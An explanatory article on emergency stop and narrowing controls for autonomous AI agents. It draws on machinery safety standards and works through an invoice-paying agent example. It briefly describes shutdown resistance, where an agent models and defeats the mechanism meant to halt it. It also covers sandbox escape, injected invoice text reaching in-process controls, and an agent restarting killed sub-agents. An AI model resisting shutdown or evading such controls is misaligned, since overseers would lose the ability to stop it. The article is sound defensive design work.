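# Partial-autonomy kill switches for AI systems: how emergency intervention is designed and how it fails

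## What a partial-autonomy kill switch is

A partial-autonomy kill switch is an emergency control for an AI system that acts without a person approving each step. The operator can stop the system entirely, or block some of its actions and let the rest continue. For example, a company might bar an AI system from making payments but let it keep sorting mail. The phrase is a description rather than an established term, and writers on the subject more often use "kill switch", "stop button" or "interruptibility".

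Engineers met the underlying problem in machinery long before anyone met it in AI, and much of the useful vocabulary comes from there.

### The emergency stop and the dead man's switch

The familiar emergency stop is a red, mushroom-shaped push button on a yellow background, but the button is only part of the device. The European Commission's *Emergency Stop Devices (MD Annex I 1.2.4.3)* (2015), a working-group paper on machinery law, defines the device as the control that gives the stop command together with all the components that then have to stop the hazardous functions quickly and without creating further risks. By that definition, a button whose command never reaches the motor is not an emergency stop. The paper also excludes light curtains, pressure mats and laser scanners, which halt a machine when someone comes too close. These belong to the machine's ordinary safety system, which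 the emergency stop supplements.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation of 2023, which applies from January 2027, turns these ideas into duties for manufacturers. The emergency stop must work at all times and in every operating mode. The stop command must stay in force until someone deliberately releases the device, and releasing it may permit a restart but must not cause one. The emergency stop may back up other safeguards but not replace them. This last rule also suits AI, because adding a stop button doesn't correct the mistake of giving a system far more access than its work requires.

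An emergency stop does nothing until someone presses it, whereas a dead man's switch lets the machine run only while someone keeps holding it. If a train driver lets go of the handle, the power goes off and the brakes come on. The switch can therefore stop the machine when the operator is unconscious or gone. But it detects pressure, not attention, so it can fail if an incapacitated driver's weight holds it down. At Waterfall, south of Sydney, a driver died of a heart attack at the controls in 2003, and his slumped body kept the pedal down. To address this, many railways use a vigilance device, which applies the brakes unless the driver responds to a signal at regular intervals.

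Industrial robots combine a dead man's switch with a speed limit when workers program them from inside their enclosures. The worker holds a three-position switch. According to the *Technical Manual* of OSHA, the US workplace-safety agency, the robot can move only while the switch is in the middle position. The robot also runs more slowly than usual during this work, at no more than 250 millimetres a second. In software, the closest equivalent to the dead man's switch is the lease, a permission that expires after a set time unless someone renews it.

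### Three categories of stop

Stopping a machine and cutting its power are separate events, and their order matters. IEC 60204-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for the electrical equipment of machines, classifies stops on this basis (IEC, 2016).

| Stop category | What happens | Power afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The power goes off at once and the machine comes to rest uncontrolled | Off |
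| 1 | The control system brings the machine to a standstill and then removes the power | Off |
| 2 | The control system brings the machine to a standstill | On |

Category 0 is often not the safest choice. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, gives the example of a legged robot that freezes in mid-stride and falls over. According to the survey, the standard generally requires emergency stops to use category 0 or 1, with a risk assessment to decide between them. It allows an exception where keeping the power on prevents a further hazard and a monitor confirms that the machine is standing still. *How machines stop in emergency situations*, an article in the trade magazine Control Design, places the ordinary emergency button in category 1, as a quick, controlled stop.

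Category 2 suits a machine that is expected to resume work. OSHA describes robots that share a floor with people and stop but stay powered when someone enters their area. Any movement during the standstill triggers an immediate emergency stop. Once the sensors confirm that everyone has left, the robot may resume without anyone pressing a restart button.

Software has rough equivalents. Revoking every password an AI system uses in the middle of a transaction resembles category 0. Letting it finish its current entry before revoking them resembles category 1, and holding it idle with its accounts still open resembles category 2. The comparison is imperfect because a factory machine usually has a power supply that someone can cut, whereas an AI system that acts in the world depends on several separate things, and losing one may leave the others working.

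### The parts of an agent

An agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it carry out multi-step tasks by using tools. Consider a company whose agent handles supplier invoices. The agent reads invoices, drafts emails, edits supplier records and issues payments. It consists of the following parts:

- The model, a large language model that takes in text and produces text.
- The model service, meaning the computers that run the model. They often belong to an outside provider, and the company reaches them over a network.
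- The agent program, which is conventional software that runs the model and turns its output into actions.
- The tools, which are outside functions such as the company's mailbox, its supplier database and its bank's payment system.
- The credentials, meaning the passwords, keys or tokens that let the agent program use those accounts and services.

To pay an invoice, the agent program sends the invoice text to the model service, together with a list of the available tools. The model returns a tool call, which is a short text in an agreed format requesting an outside function. In this case it names the payment tool, the supplier and the amount. No money has moved yet. The agent program reads the request, runs any checks its developers wrote, attaches the bank credential and sends the instruction to the bank. The bank's reply goes back to the model as more text, and the cycle starts again.

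The model's output therefore does nothing until the agent program executes it. If the program discards the tool call, the payment does not happen, however the model arrived at the call. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how people halt dangerous technologies, distinguishes agents from ordinary chatbots by this same step. An agent has direct access to tools, so it takes actions that a chatbot would only describe.

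People can intervene between a model's output and its execution without altering the model, but they have little time to do so. Once a bank has accepted a payment instruction, switching off the model won't bring the money back. Some agents can also run code, and a program they started can keep running after the model stops. So can sub-agents, which are other agents given part of the work.

The invoice agent makes 60 tool calls a minute. Three are payments averaging €400, so the agent pays out €1,200 a minute, or €72,000 an hour. The other 57 calls vary in risk. Reading an invoice changes nothing, and a drafted email stays in a folder until someone sends it. Editing a supplier record moves no money immediately, but a wrong account number will misdirect every later payment to that supplier. These four kinds of action form the agent's capability set, the list of what it may do at a given moment.

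### Two meanings of partial autonomy

"Partial autonomy" can mean that an agent acts alone only until someone intervenes, or that it keeps some of its functions and loses others after an intervention.

The first meaning concerns how closely people supervise the agent in normal operation. At the low end of the autonomy range Perez describes, a tool proposes an action and a person approves it. Systems further up handle well-defined subtasks, or hand control back when they meet something unexpected. At the top, a system runs continuously, subject only to a human override. The invoice agent belongs near the top.

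Requiring approval for every step would make it a different kind of system. A person would have to judge one tool call a second. Even if only payments needed approval, that person would face a decision every twenty seconds, all day, and would probably start clicking without reading. A kill switch lets the agent work at its own speed, but the agent also keeps going when no supervisor is present, whereas under step-by-step approval it would do nothing.

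In its second meaning, the term refers to a control that can do more than switch a system on or off. Perez objects to the term "kill switch" partly because it implies that stopping is a single act that takes a machine from running to not running. The EU AI Act reflects the same view in requiring high-risk systems to have "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". Perez instead proposes a range of options, from hard stops that revoke a system's identity and authorisations to soft stops that collapse its permissions or its access to tools.

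Removing payments from the invoice agent's capability set would leave 57 of its 60 calls a minute unaffected. This is narrowing, in which the agent loses some actions but keeps running. A full stop would end all of its activity, including its sub-agents and queued work, and unread invoices would pile up. If a full stop is the only option, the operator has reason to hesitate over a doubtful case, and the agent pays out €1,200 for each minute of delay.

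In June 2026, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Perez recounts that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. The order concerned access to a model rather than an agent's permissions, but the mechanism is the same, because Anthropic had to stop all access when it had no way to stop only some of it.

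*ARC-2* (2026), a proposed scheme for governing autonomous systems, also treats withdrawing a physical machine's authority and physically stopping it as separate actions. Its protocol first moves the machine into a mode with reduced capability and defined safety margins. If a handover cannot finish within the time allowed, the machine makes a controlled stop of category 1 or 2. A breach of a hard safety limit may require an immediate category 0 stop, whatever the machine is doing.

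The two meanings of partial autonomy are independent. An agent can run unattended with only an on/off switch over it, and an agent that needs approval for every step can still lose some of its tools. A partial-autonomy kill switch involves both meanings, because the agent acts without step-by-step approval and the switch can restrict what it may do as well as stop it. This is broader than the usual definition. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) defines a kill switch as a safety device that immediately halts a running system, and places the ability to halt in the environment around the process rather than in the process itself. A partial-autonomy kill switch need not halt everything, but there is good reason to keep its controls outside the process.

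### What a good switch must do

A partial-autonomy kill switch has to act in time, reach every part of the agent, leave a safe state behind, resist tampering, and respond only to people authorized to use it. The first four requirements have close counterparts in machine safety, but the last differs from machine safety practice.

A kill switch's response time is counted from the moment the harm begins, so it includes any delay before someone presses the button. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Perez recounts that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, until a transit employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later. In twenty minutes, the invoice agent would make 60 payments worth €24,000. A faster button would not have helped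 at the escalator, and there are limits to how fast any stop can be. Perez gives the example of trains, whose stopping distance is set by the physics of braking, so regulators limit their speed and spacing to let them stop safely. Similarly, a cap on the number or size of an agent's payments limits the damage it can do before it is stopped.

Stopping every part of an agent is harder than stopping every part of most machines. When machines work together, the Machinery Regulation requires their stop controls to also stop related equipment that may be dangerous if it keeps running. For the invoice agent, related equipment includes queued payments, sub-agents, and any other program that holds a copy of the bank credential. The company may own some of these and rent others. Perez warns that stopping an agent at one point may leave its activity running elsewhere.

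A safe state is a condition in which the system can remain without causing further harm, and a sudden halt does not guarantee one. The regulation requires that no piece a machine is holding may fall when the machine stops. An AI agent can also cause harm by stopping partway through a task. Suppose it stops after the bank has accepted a payment but before it marks the invoice as paid. The next person to open the file sees an unpaid invoice and pays it again. Suppliers still expect to be paid during a long stop, so it requires a fallback, a simpler system or human procedure that takes over the work.

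Outsiders, colleagues or the agent itself can tamper with a kill switch. The regulation requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties where the risks call for it. A more ordinary threat is that colleagues may bypass a switch that interrupts the invoice agent every hour for no good reason. Similarly, boaters are supposed to wear a cord that cuts the engine if they go overboard, but some tie it to the boat for convenience. Tampering by the agent has no equivalent in older machinery. Perez observes that a train resists stopping only through its momentum, whereas a sufficiently capable agent can model the mechanism meant to halt it and act to defeat it. Behaviour by which a model hinders or avoids being stopped is called shutdown resistance. It is the strongest reason for keeping the switch outside the agent, as Lee and colleagues' definition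 does, and for ensuring that none of the agent's credentials can alter the switch.

By contrast, anyone standing nearby can press the button in a factory or on an escalator. That works because the danger is visible and a needless stop usually does little damage, although Perez notes that an abrupt stop can injure escalator riders. A software switch may accept commands over a network from people nobody can see, and anyone who gains access to it can halt a company's payments. It therefore needs an identity check, which takes time. Physical buttons involve a smaller version of this conflict. Manufacturers sometimes put a collar around an emergency button to prevent accidental presses, which the European Commission paper accepts only if the collar does not make the button harder to reach. For the invoice agent, a login that takes two minutes in an emergency would let through another six payments,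 or €2,400.

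## Grades of intervention, from fewer permissions to a full stop

Access-control software usually either allows or denies a request. An operator with doubts about the invoice agent may want something in between, such as holding one payment until someone has checked it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes six such responses, called interruption primitives: pause, escalate, narrow, modify, defer and rollback.

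Tallam's design places a policy engine between the agent and the company's systems. The engine examines each step the agent proposes and selects a response, which the company's existing controls over its network, logins, devices and data carry out. The engine and those four sets of controls are the five planes in the paper's title.

### Seven points in the agent's loop

The engine can step in at seven points while the agent works. For a supplier's invoice, they are:

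1. Plan formation: the agent settles on a series of steps, such as reading the invoice, checking the supplier and paying.
2. Context retrieval: it fetches the invoice and the supplier's record.
3. Tool selection: it chooses the payment tool.
4. Argument generation: it fills in the account number and the amount.
5. Action commit: the agent program sends the instruction to the bank.
6. Output return: the bank's reply goes back to the model.
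7. Audit emission: the engine seals its record of what happened and on whose authority.

Action commit is the last point at which the engine can block a payment without anyone having to recover the money. It is also the only point that every agent program exposes to outside software, because the tool call has to pass through it. According to Tallam, few programs expose plan formation, and support for the points in between is inconsistent. A company with an ordinary agent program may therefore be able to intervene at only one of the seven points. Intervening there can block a single bad payment but is a poor way to catch a bad plan, because the engine receives the call to the bank and little of the reason for it.

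### Six responses to a proposed step

A pause suspends the agent until a stated condition holds. The engine takes the agent's current state, the condition and an optional time limit, and returns a suspended agent and a token for resuming it. The agent program must therefore be able to save its state in the middle of a task and continue from there. A time limit makes a pause risky as an emergency control, because the agent resumes when the limit runs out, even if the condition still doesn't hold. An operator who uses a pause as a stop should leave out the time limit, just as a factory's emergency stop must not restart the machine by itself.

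Escalation hands the decision to a higher authority, which may be a person, an agent with wider powers or an outside approval process. The engine sends the authority the agent's state and the context it needs to decide, and the agent waits. The authority can reply with any of the six responses, so a manager asked about a doubtful payment could respond by narrowing the agent's permissions. The company needs a system that stores pending requests, notifies the right person and resumes the agent when the answer arrives.

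Tallam bases approval on what an action achieves rather than what it is called. A rule that requires approval for emails to outsiders misses a calendar invitation containing the same details. For the invoice agent, a rule about payments should also cover changes to a supplier's account number, since both determine where money goes. In a banking example, Tallam sends every transfer for approval because nobody can quietly reverse an executed payment. For the invoice agent, someone would again have to make a decision every twenty seconds, which is unworkable. Requiring approval only above a set amount reduces the load, but Tallam warns that an agent can reach the same total through several smaller payments. A cap on the running total prevents this without anyone having to approve ordinary payments.

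Narrowing lets the agent keep running with fewer capabilities. The engine takes the agent's state and a list of capabilities to remove, and every later check uses the smaller set. The change can last for one tool call or for the rest of the session. The agent program must allow the capability set to change while the agent runs, and the change must reach every system that relies on the set. The login system matters most, because a bank credential issued before the change may still work after it.

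With modification, the engine rewrites the proposed step before it takes effect. The engine needs the agent's state, the proposed step and a rule for rewriting it, and the agent program must accept the substitute. Tallam's example replaces a sensitive identifier with a stand-in code, so neither the tool nor the agent handles the real one. The agent continues as if it had proposed the new version, so if the engine cut a €900 payment to €400, the agent might close an invoice on which the company still owes €500.

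Deferral holds an action until an outside condition is true, up to a deadline. The engine might hold a payment until the bank has confirmed the supplier's account. Deferral requires the agent's state, the condition, the deadline, and a component that watches for the condition and wakes the agent. If the deadline passes first, the engine decides again, and often pauses the agent or escalates. For a doubtful payment, deferral is safer than a timed pause, which lets the agent resume when the time runs out.

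Rollback returns the agent to an earlier checkpoint and runs a compensating action for each external effect the agent has had since then. The engine needs the current state, the checkpoint and a log of those effects. The agent program must have saved the checkpoint, and each connected system must offer a way to undo its part. Some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone. Tallam considers rollback the most demanding of the six.

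Tallam claims that all six responses are available at every point in the loop, but a table in the same paper omits rollback at context retrieval and deferral at argument generation. At audit emission, the table allows only changes to the record itself, or compensation afterwards. The table is the better guide for anyone building the system.

None of the six ends the agent. Tallam treats a denial as an indefinite pause, which leaves the agent suspended but able to resume. The definition of a pause doesn't cover sub-agents or queued payments. A company that adopted the scheme as a partial-autonomy kill switch would therefore have to add a full stop.

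### The mathematics of narrowing

Tallam represents an agent's authority as a chain. It starts with the person or department the agent acts for and gains a link with each delegation. Each link holds an identity, a capability set, the time of delegation and a time limit. Suppose the finance department delegates to the invoice agent, which in turn delegates its payment runs to a sub-agent. Call their capability sets K₀, K₁ and K₂. Each set must lie within the one above it:

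K₂ ⊆ K₁ ⊆ K₀

The engine checks this rule at the moment of delegation and rejects any attempt to hand on a capability that the delegator lacks. The sub-agent's effective capability set, K\*, contains only what all the sets in its chain share, after the engine has removed every expired capability:

K\* = K₀ ∩ K₁ ∩ K₂

If nothing has expired, K\* is the same as K₂, because K₂ already lies within the other two sets. The intersection becomes useful when leases run out. A delegated lease can't be longer than the lease above it, but it can start later, so it can end later. Suppose the invoice agent receives a ten-minute lease on "pay" at 9:00 and gives the sub-agent a ten-minute lease at 9:08. The sub-agent's lease runs until 9:18, but the invoice agent's ends at 9:10. From then on, "pay" is missing from the intersection, so neither agent can pay.

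Suppose the finance department and the invoice agent both hold {read, draft, edit, pay}, and the sub-agent needs only {read, pay}. If the company removes "pay" from the invoice agent before the sub-agent starts, the rule limits the sub-agent to {read}, because the invoice agent can't pass on a capability it no longer has.

The outcome is different if the sub-agent is already running. Tallam's engine narrows an agent by adding a link to that agent's chain, but the sub-agent's existing chain doesn't contain the new link. Each older link keeps the capability set from the time of delegation. Tallam chose this deliberately so that the delegator's later gains or losses don't count. By the formula, the sub-agent's effective set is still {read, pay}. If the sub-agent makes all three payments each minute, €1,200 a minute still goes out even after the company narrows the invoice agent.

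| Situation | Invoice agent may | Sub-agent may |
|---|---|---|
| Before narrowing | read, draft, edit, pay | read, pay |
| After narrowing, if the sub-agent starts later | read, draft, edit | read |
| After narrowing the invoice agent alone, with the sub-agent already running | read, draft, edit | read, pay |
| After narrowing both | read, draft, edit | read |

One remedy is to add the same restriction to the chain of every running sub-agent. The company can't edit the older links, because each carries a cryptographic signature that would no longer match. It therefore needs an up-to-date list of its sub-agents, including any that other sub-agents have started.

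Short leases work even when that list is incomplete. Tallam's design gives every permission an end date and has a controller renew it at intervals. If the lease on "pay" lasts five minutes and the controller stops renewing it, the sub-agent can make at most 15 more payments, worth €6,000. A one-minute lease limits the loss to three payments, or €1,200. But the controller has to renew it every minute, and a fault in the controller would soon halt legitimate payments too.

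### What the reference implementation measured

Tallam built the policy engine and tested it on 5,000 randomly generated chains of up to six links. The engine computed the correct intersection every time. It also rejected all 5,000 attempts to delegate a capability that the delegator lacked.

Decisions took 4.9 to 15.4 microseconds on average, depending on the length of the chain, and 99% took less than 20. The figure of "single-digit microseconds" in the paper's abstract is true of three of the five chain lengths tested. The difference doesn't matter for an agent that makes one tool call a second. Issuing a credential with reduced powers takes longer, tens of milliseconds by Tallam's estimate, but that is also fast enough.

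These results show that the engine performs its set arithmetic correctly and quickly, but not that it protects a company, because the tests simulated both the agent and the four sets of controls. Tallam states that the paper offers no formal proof of its guarantees and no test on a live agent benchmark. The paper also doesn't report a test in which a restriction arrives while a sub-agent is already at work, the case in which the formula leaves "pay" in place.

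### Coarser schemes

Guidance from a 2026 conference of AI-safety researchers in Singapore arranges interventions on agents by severity. Operators should be able to throttle, pause, isolate and finally terminate an agent. They should also be able to redirect it mid-task without ending the job. Under the guidance, developers should build these controls outside the agent's reasoning, where the agent can't tamper with them. The organisation that deploys the agent decides how serious an anomaly must be to trigger each step. Whoever controls the environment the agent runs in is responsible for reversing the agent's effects where necessary.

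Throttling the invoice agent from three payments a minute to one would reduce the outflow from €72,000 to €24,000 an hour. Isolation would cut the agent's connections to the bank, the mailbox and the supplier database but leave it available for inspection. Tallam's six responses include neither throttling nor termination, although the network controls in that design can limit how often an agent calls a service. The Singapore ladder, in turn, has no step for rewriting an action or for holding it until a condition is true.

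The schemes differ because Tallam's engine evaluates one proposed step at a time, mostly without human involvement, whereas the ladder describes the condition of the whole agent after an operator has decided that something is wrong. A company could use both. The engine would handle a single doubtful payment, and a run of them would move the agent up the ladder.

CSIRO's *AI Mode Switcher*, a design pattern from Australia's national science agency, is simpler than either. It lets the user or operator turn a product's AI component on or off at any time. The pattern also lets a person approve or override the AI's decisions, provides a fallback that can return the system to its state before a decision, and includes a built-in guard that allows the AI to operate only under set conditions. CSIRO cites Baidu's autonomous minibus, in which a staff member can take over by braking.

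The mode switcher depends on the product still working without its AI. A minibus with a driver on board can run without it, but the invoice agent has no manual mode unless the company keeps one. CSIRO warns that performance after the switch depends heavily on the non-AI parts, and that repeated switching can disrupt systems that have to respond in real time.

Commercial products mostly resemble the stronger grades of intervention. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* describes a control from the security company CrowdStrike that stops an agent, prevents it from relaunching and bars it from the corporate network. A rival product from Straiker can also suspend a single agent or narrow its permissions by revoking access to particular tools and data. These descriptions come from the vendors, and TechRadar reports no independent tests.

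Many companies use much weaker interventions. PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents* cites a January survey of 418 IT and security workers by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Asked what they do when an agent goes beyond its task, 11% said they block it automatically, 38% said they leave the decision to a person, and 24% said they only record the event.

### How much work survives a restriction

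The main argument for finer control is that it lets useful work continue. An operator can also justify a mild restriction on weaker evidence than a full stop would need. The amount of work that continues depends on what the restriction removes, and a count of tool calls can overstate it. Without "pay", the invoice agent still makes 57 of its 60 calls a minute but settles no invoices.

*LEANGUARD* (2026), a study of a guard that checks tool calls against formally verified rules, measured the effect of a severe restriction, a read-only mode that blocks every action that changes something. In this mode, the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. Most of the tasks evidently required changing at least one record. The mode also stopped every attack that relied on making a change, as any mode that blocks all changes would.

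A more selective restriction can reduce task completion far less. Tallam cites CaMeL, a defence that tracks where an agent's data comes from and blocks unauthorised flows. Agents with CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard benchmark, compared with 84% without it. The two pairs of figures come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Still, they suggest that a company should work out in advance which capabilities its tasks depend on, instead of falling back on read-only mode in an emergency.

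The accuracy of each block matters as well. *TACT-Bench* (2026), a test of agents under pressure from manipulative conversations, compared guards that block individual tool calls. Of the episodes that contained a block, 91.7% still ended in the correct safe state with a precise guard, compared with 64.6% with a cruder one. The cruder guard also sometimes permanently blocked an authorised call, and almost every ordinary task in which that happened failed.

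Some of these errors arise because a guard that must label every action safe or unsafe has no good label for an uncertain one. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) argues that such guards send every uncertain case to the user, who learns to approve the alerts without checking them. It proposes a small guard model that chooses whether to execute an action, ask the user or refuse. The model outperformed the existing guards in the study's comparison. However, the operator has to set the threshold between the answers by hand, and the tests covered only office and enterprise work. A company's finance department does similar work, but it would still need to tune the threshold on its own invoices.

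### Steering instead of stopping

A guard can also send the agent the reason it blocked an action and let the agent try something else. Suppose the invoice agent proposes a payment to a supplier whose account number changed yesterday. The guard blocks the payment and sends back a message that nobody has confirmed the new account. The agent can then draft an email asking a colleague to confirm it, and move on to the next invoice.

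*OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer's screen and keyboard, uses a guard that sorts each proposed action into allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. If an action is unrelated or unsafe, the computer doesn't carry it out, and the agent receives a short explanation and proposes a new action from the same state. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), the agent must also decide whether any change could make the action safe. If none could, it must refuse. Otherwise it must revise the action, and the guard checks the revised version.

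*Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) moves the rules out of the guard model and into the software environment where the agent runs. That software records the agent's activity in database tables, tracks how each piece of data moves and checks those movements against written policies. When a movement breaks a policy, the agent receives feedback specific to that policy and the situation. On AgentDyn, a benchmark that includes attacks on agents, none of the attacks succeeded, and the agents completed more tasks than they did with no defence.

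If that result holds more widely, a safeguard need not reduce useful work. But the result comes from one benchmark, and the method can enforce only policies that someone has written. Summers and colleagues enforce those policies in the environment, so a block holds even if the model ignores the feedback. The quality of the next attempt still depends on the model, and a compromised agent could use the feedback to search for something the guard will accept. A sensible design therefore pauses the agent after a set number of attempts. Steering also doesn't address sub-agents or queued work, so it can reduce how often a company needs a full stop but can't replace one.

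### What can go wrong with finer control

Narrowing can leave a harmful combination of permitted actions in place. If the company removes "pay", the invoice agent can still edit supplier records. A clerk who takes over the payments will probably trust those records, and will send money to the wrong account if the agent has entered a wrong number. The operator has to work backwards from the harm and remove "edit" together with "pay". Tallam's engine can apply rules to a whole session, such as blocking messages to outsiders once an agent has read confidential material, but someone has to think of the dangerous combination beforehand and write the rule.

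Restrictions on tool calls also miss harm caused by what the agent writes. In customer-service and travel tasks, *LEANGUARD* found that attacks of this kind succeeded in 30.2% of episodes with the guard, compared with 41.0% without it. The invoice agent's drafts carry a similar risk, because a colleague may send an email that contains false bank details.

Finer control also requires more components, and each of them can fail. Tallam acknowledges that no existing policy language can express everything the engine needs. In most companies, different teams run the network, logins, devices and data systems, all of which may have to act on a single decision. By default, Tallam's design blocks an action if any required control fails. To save time, a company can let slower controls finish after the action, with a rollback if they fail. That setting would be wrong for payments, because the money may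 be impossible to recover by the time the failure appears.

The policy engine is a single point of failure. Tallam calls its compromise potentially catastrophic, since an attacker who controlled the engine would control every decision. Signed records might expose the takeover afterwards but wouldn't prevent it. A full stop that ran through the engine would then be useless, so the company needs one that works without it, such as having the bank revoke the agent's credential.

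## Where the switch sits in software

A company can cut off its invoice agent by revoking the agent's bank credential, ending its process, blocking its tool calls at a gateway, disconnecting it from the network, or closing its connection to the model service. Each method leaves something running, so a full stop usually takes more than one.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave a similar warning in interim advice on 20 August 2026. Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, reports that the NCSC wants organisations always to be able to "pull the plug" on an agent, and that this may take more than stopping the AI process. The NCSC also recommends controls that quickly restrict the agent's network access and interrupt its communication with the model. The advice followed several incidents in which AI models took actions nobody had authorised, according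 to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

| Site of the cut | What stops | What may keep running | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's process | The loop that turns model output into tool calls | Sub-agents, programs the agent started, queued payments | Whoever runs the computer |
| Credentials | Use of the account from any computer | The agent, and its work with other accounts | The service that issued the credential |
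| Gateway | Tool calls that pass through it | Calls that take another route, payments already passed on | The company or its gateway supplier |
| Network | Traffic to and from the agent's computer | Programs on that computer, jobs already with other systems | The network team or cloud provider |
| Model service | New output from the model | Tool calls already issued, code already running | The company for its own connection, the provider for the service |

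### The agent's process

An operating system can end a process, which is a running program, almost instantly. Once the agent program ends, nothing is left to read the model's output or make the next tool call. The model service may still finish an answer it has started, but the agent won't receive it.

Killing the agent's process requires no help from the bank or the model provider, but it stops only that one process on one computer. If the agent has written and started a script to convert invoices from one format to another, the script keeps running because it is a separate process. Killing the agent also does not stop a payment instruction that has already left the computer.

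Whoever runs the computer controls the agent's process. If a company rents an agent from a vendor as an online service, the vendor runs the computer, and the company can end the process only through whatever button the vendor provides. Before signing the contract, the company should find out whether that button ends the process or only closes the window on the screen.

### The credentials

A revoked credential stops working wherever it is used, because the bank checks it. Revoking it therefore also blocks payments from sub-agents and forgotten copies of the agent that the company couldn't have found in time. The invoice agent keeps running. It can still draft emails and edit supplier records, and it may keep proposing payments that the bank rejects.

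Revoking an agent's credential also cuts off anyone or anything else that uses it. If the payroll program shares the credential, salaries stop as well. If the agent works under a finance clerk's login, the clerk is locked out just when someone has to take over the payments. The NCSC advises giving each agent its own identity, separate from those of people and other systems, with only the permissions its task requires. Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular gives similar advice in IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated*.

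The bank controls this cut, so the company needs an agreed way to request it that also works at night and at weekends.

### The gateway

A gateway is a server between the agent program and its tools. It receives each tool call, checks it and passes it on. Because it can distinguish a payment from a draft email, it is the natural place for narrowing. It is also a good place to monitor the agent. Sherlock suggests looking there for spikes in the rate of calls and unusually large data transfers.

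A gateway can also hold the credentials. The NCSC suggests using a proxy, a server that forwards requests, to add the credential to each request without exposing it to the agent. The agent then has no bank credential to copy, store or pass to a sub-agent.

All this works only for calls that go through the gateway. If the agent has its own bank credential and its computer can reach the bank directly, it can bypass the gateway. Dobrin and Chmiel's main test of a control, in *The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (2026), is whether it sits on the only path between the agent and the action. They argue that several recent products fail this test because the agent's own software has to call the check. They also object to login schemes that give the agent the credential authorising its own actions, since the agent then decides when to use it. Dobrin and Chmiel work for ARYA Labs, which developed the system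 they favour, so their comparison of products is not independent. The test is still a good one, and the company can meet it by keeping the bank credential in the gateway and having the bank accept connections only from there.

One safety kernel is a separate program that must authorise each consequential action of an AI system. Its kill switch is the autonomy ceiling, a setting that limits how far the system may act without a person. When the ceiling is zero, the kernel refuses every change, harmful or not. In a test on a system that modifies its own components, the kernel refused all 300 changes proposed at that setting, including 91 harmless ones. An operator can therefore stop all changes without working out which are dangerous.

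The paper states several limits. The test covered one application, and it recorded the kernel's decisions without checking that an authorised change would then take lasting effect. No outside team has yet tried to break a live deployment. The machine-checked proof covers the rule for refusing when contact fails, but not the code that signs permissions or evaluates policies. The design also assumes that the operator's computers and signing key are secure, and it can't prevent an insider from misusing the key. If the kernel is overloaded, it is designed to refuse requests, which is safe for the bank account but halts legitimate payments.

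### The network

The NCSC recommends denying network access by default and allowing only the connections an agent needs. With a gateway in place, the invoice agent's computer needs two connections, one to the gateway and one to the model service. The network team can cut the agent off by deleting both from the allowlist. They don't have to log in to the agent's computer to do this, so it works even if that computer no longer responds to commands.

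After the connection is cut, programs on the computer keep running, and many retry failed requests. If someone restores the connection before clearing the computer, the retries will succeed. The bank also continues to process instructions it has already accepted.

A complete disconnection also stops the operator from collecting the computer's logs or telling it to end a process. To prevent this, the company can keep a separate management connection that the agent's programs cannot use.

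The NCSC grades network restrictions on four levels, from unrestricted access to a locally run model with no external network. At the strictest level, the invoice agent couldn't pay anyone, but it could prepare a file of payments for a person to check and upload. The NCSC warns that an agent might discover a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment it runs in, so it recommends several layers of isolation and regular checks of their settings. The same risk is a reason not to rely on the network cut alone.

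### The connection to the model service

When an agent program is cut off from the model, it receives no new decisions. It waits, retries or stops, and so do any sub-agents that depend on the same connection. The company can cut the connection itself by revoking its key for the service or blocking the service's address. If every agent has a separate key, the company can cut off one and leave the others working.

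The stop does not affect tool calls the model has already returned. A model can request several calls in one reply, and the agent program will run them all unless something else stops it. Some agent programs also switch to a second provider when the first one fails. This is meant to improve reliability, but in an emergency it undoes the stop, so the company has to block the backup provider at the same time.

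The provider can cut the connection from its side, usually for a whole account or, as in Anthropic's case, for everyone. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* points out that disconnecting users from a data centre works on nearly all current AI systems because third parties host them. A model on a company's own computers is harder for outsiders to stop, because they would need remote access and the owner would have to leave the switch intact. Building switches into chips is one proposed solution. For the company itself, a local model is simpler to stop because its staff can shut down the model server.

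### Outside the model's reasoning and beyond its permissions

An operator could also tell the agent to stop. That works only if the model receives the message, interprets it correctly and complies. The model receives nothing while the agent program waits for a slow tool to finish.

A standing instruction has similar weaknesses. The NCSC warns that agents may interpret instructions literally or in unexpected ways, and that they can lose important constraints during a long task. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, and the agent program may compress earlier text to make room. An agent told to stop paying invoices whenever a manager objects might have lost that instruction by the thousandth invoice of the day. The NCSC suggests repeating critical instructions, but says organisations should not rely on prompts alone.

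The invoices are another risk because they contain text from outsiders, which can influence what a model does next. Dobrin and Chmiel argue that such inputs can reach any control inside the agent's own process. A gateway that checks a payment against a fixed list of permissions doesn't process the invoice, so the invoice's text can't influence the check. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* points out that an order to stop is of little use if the agent can keep using its tools.

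A switch in separate software can still fail if the agent's permissions extend to that software, even if the agent has no motive to interfere. Suppose the company lets the invoice agent restart failed jobs so that stuck payment runs don't have to wait until morning. If an operator ends one of its sub-agents, the agent treats this as a failed job and restarts the sub-agent. The agent has done what the company asked, and the mistake was in the permission. Dobrin and Chmiel's rule is that the system under control may read the control's interface but may not write to its code, settings or stored data. Under this rule, the invoice agent can find out that it has lost "pay" but has no account that could restore it.

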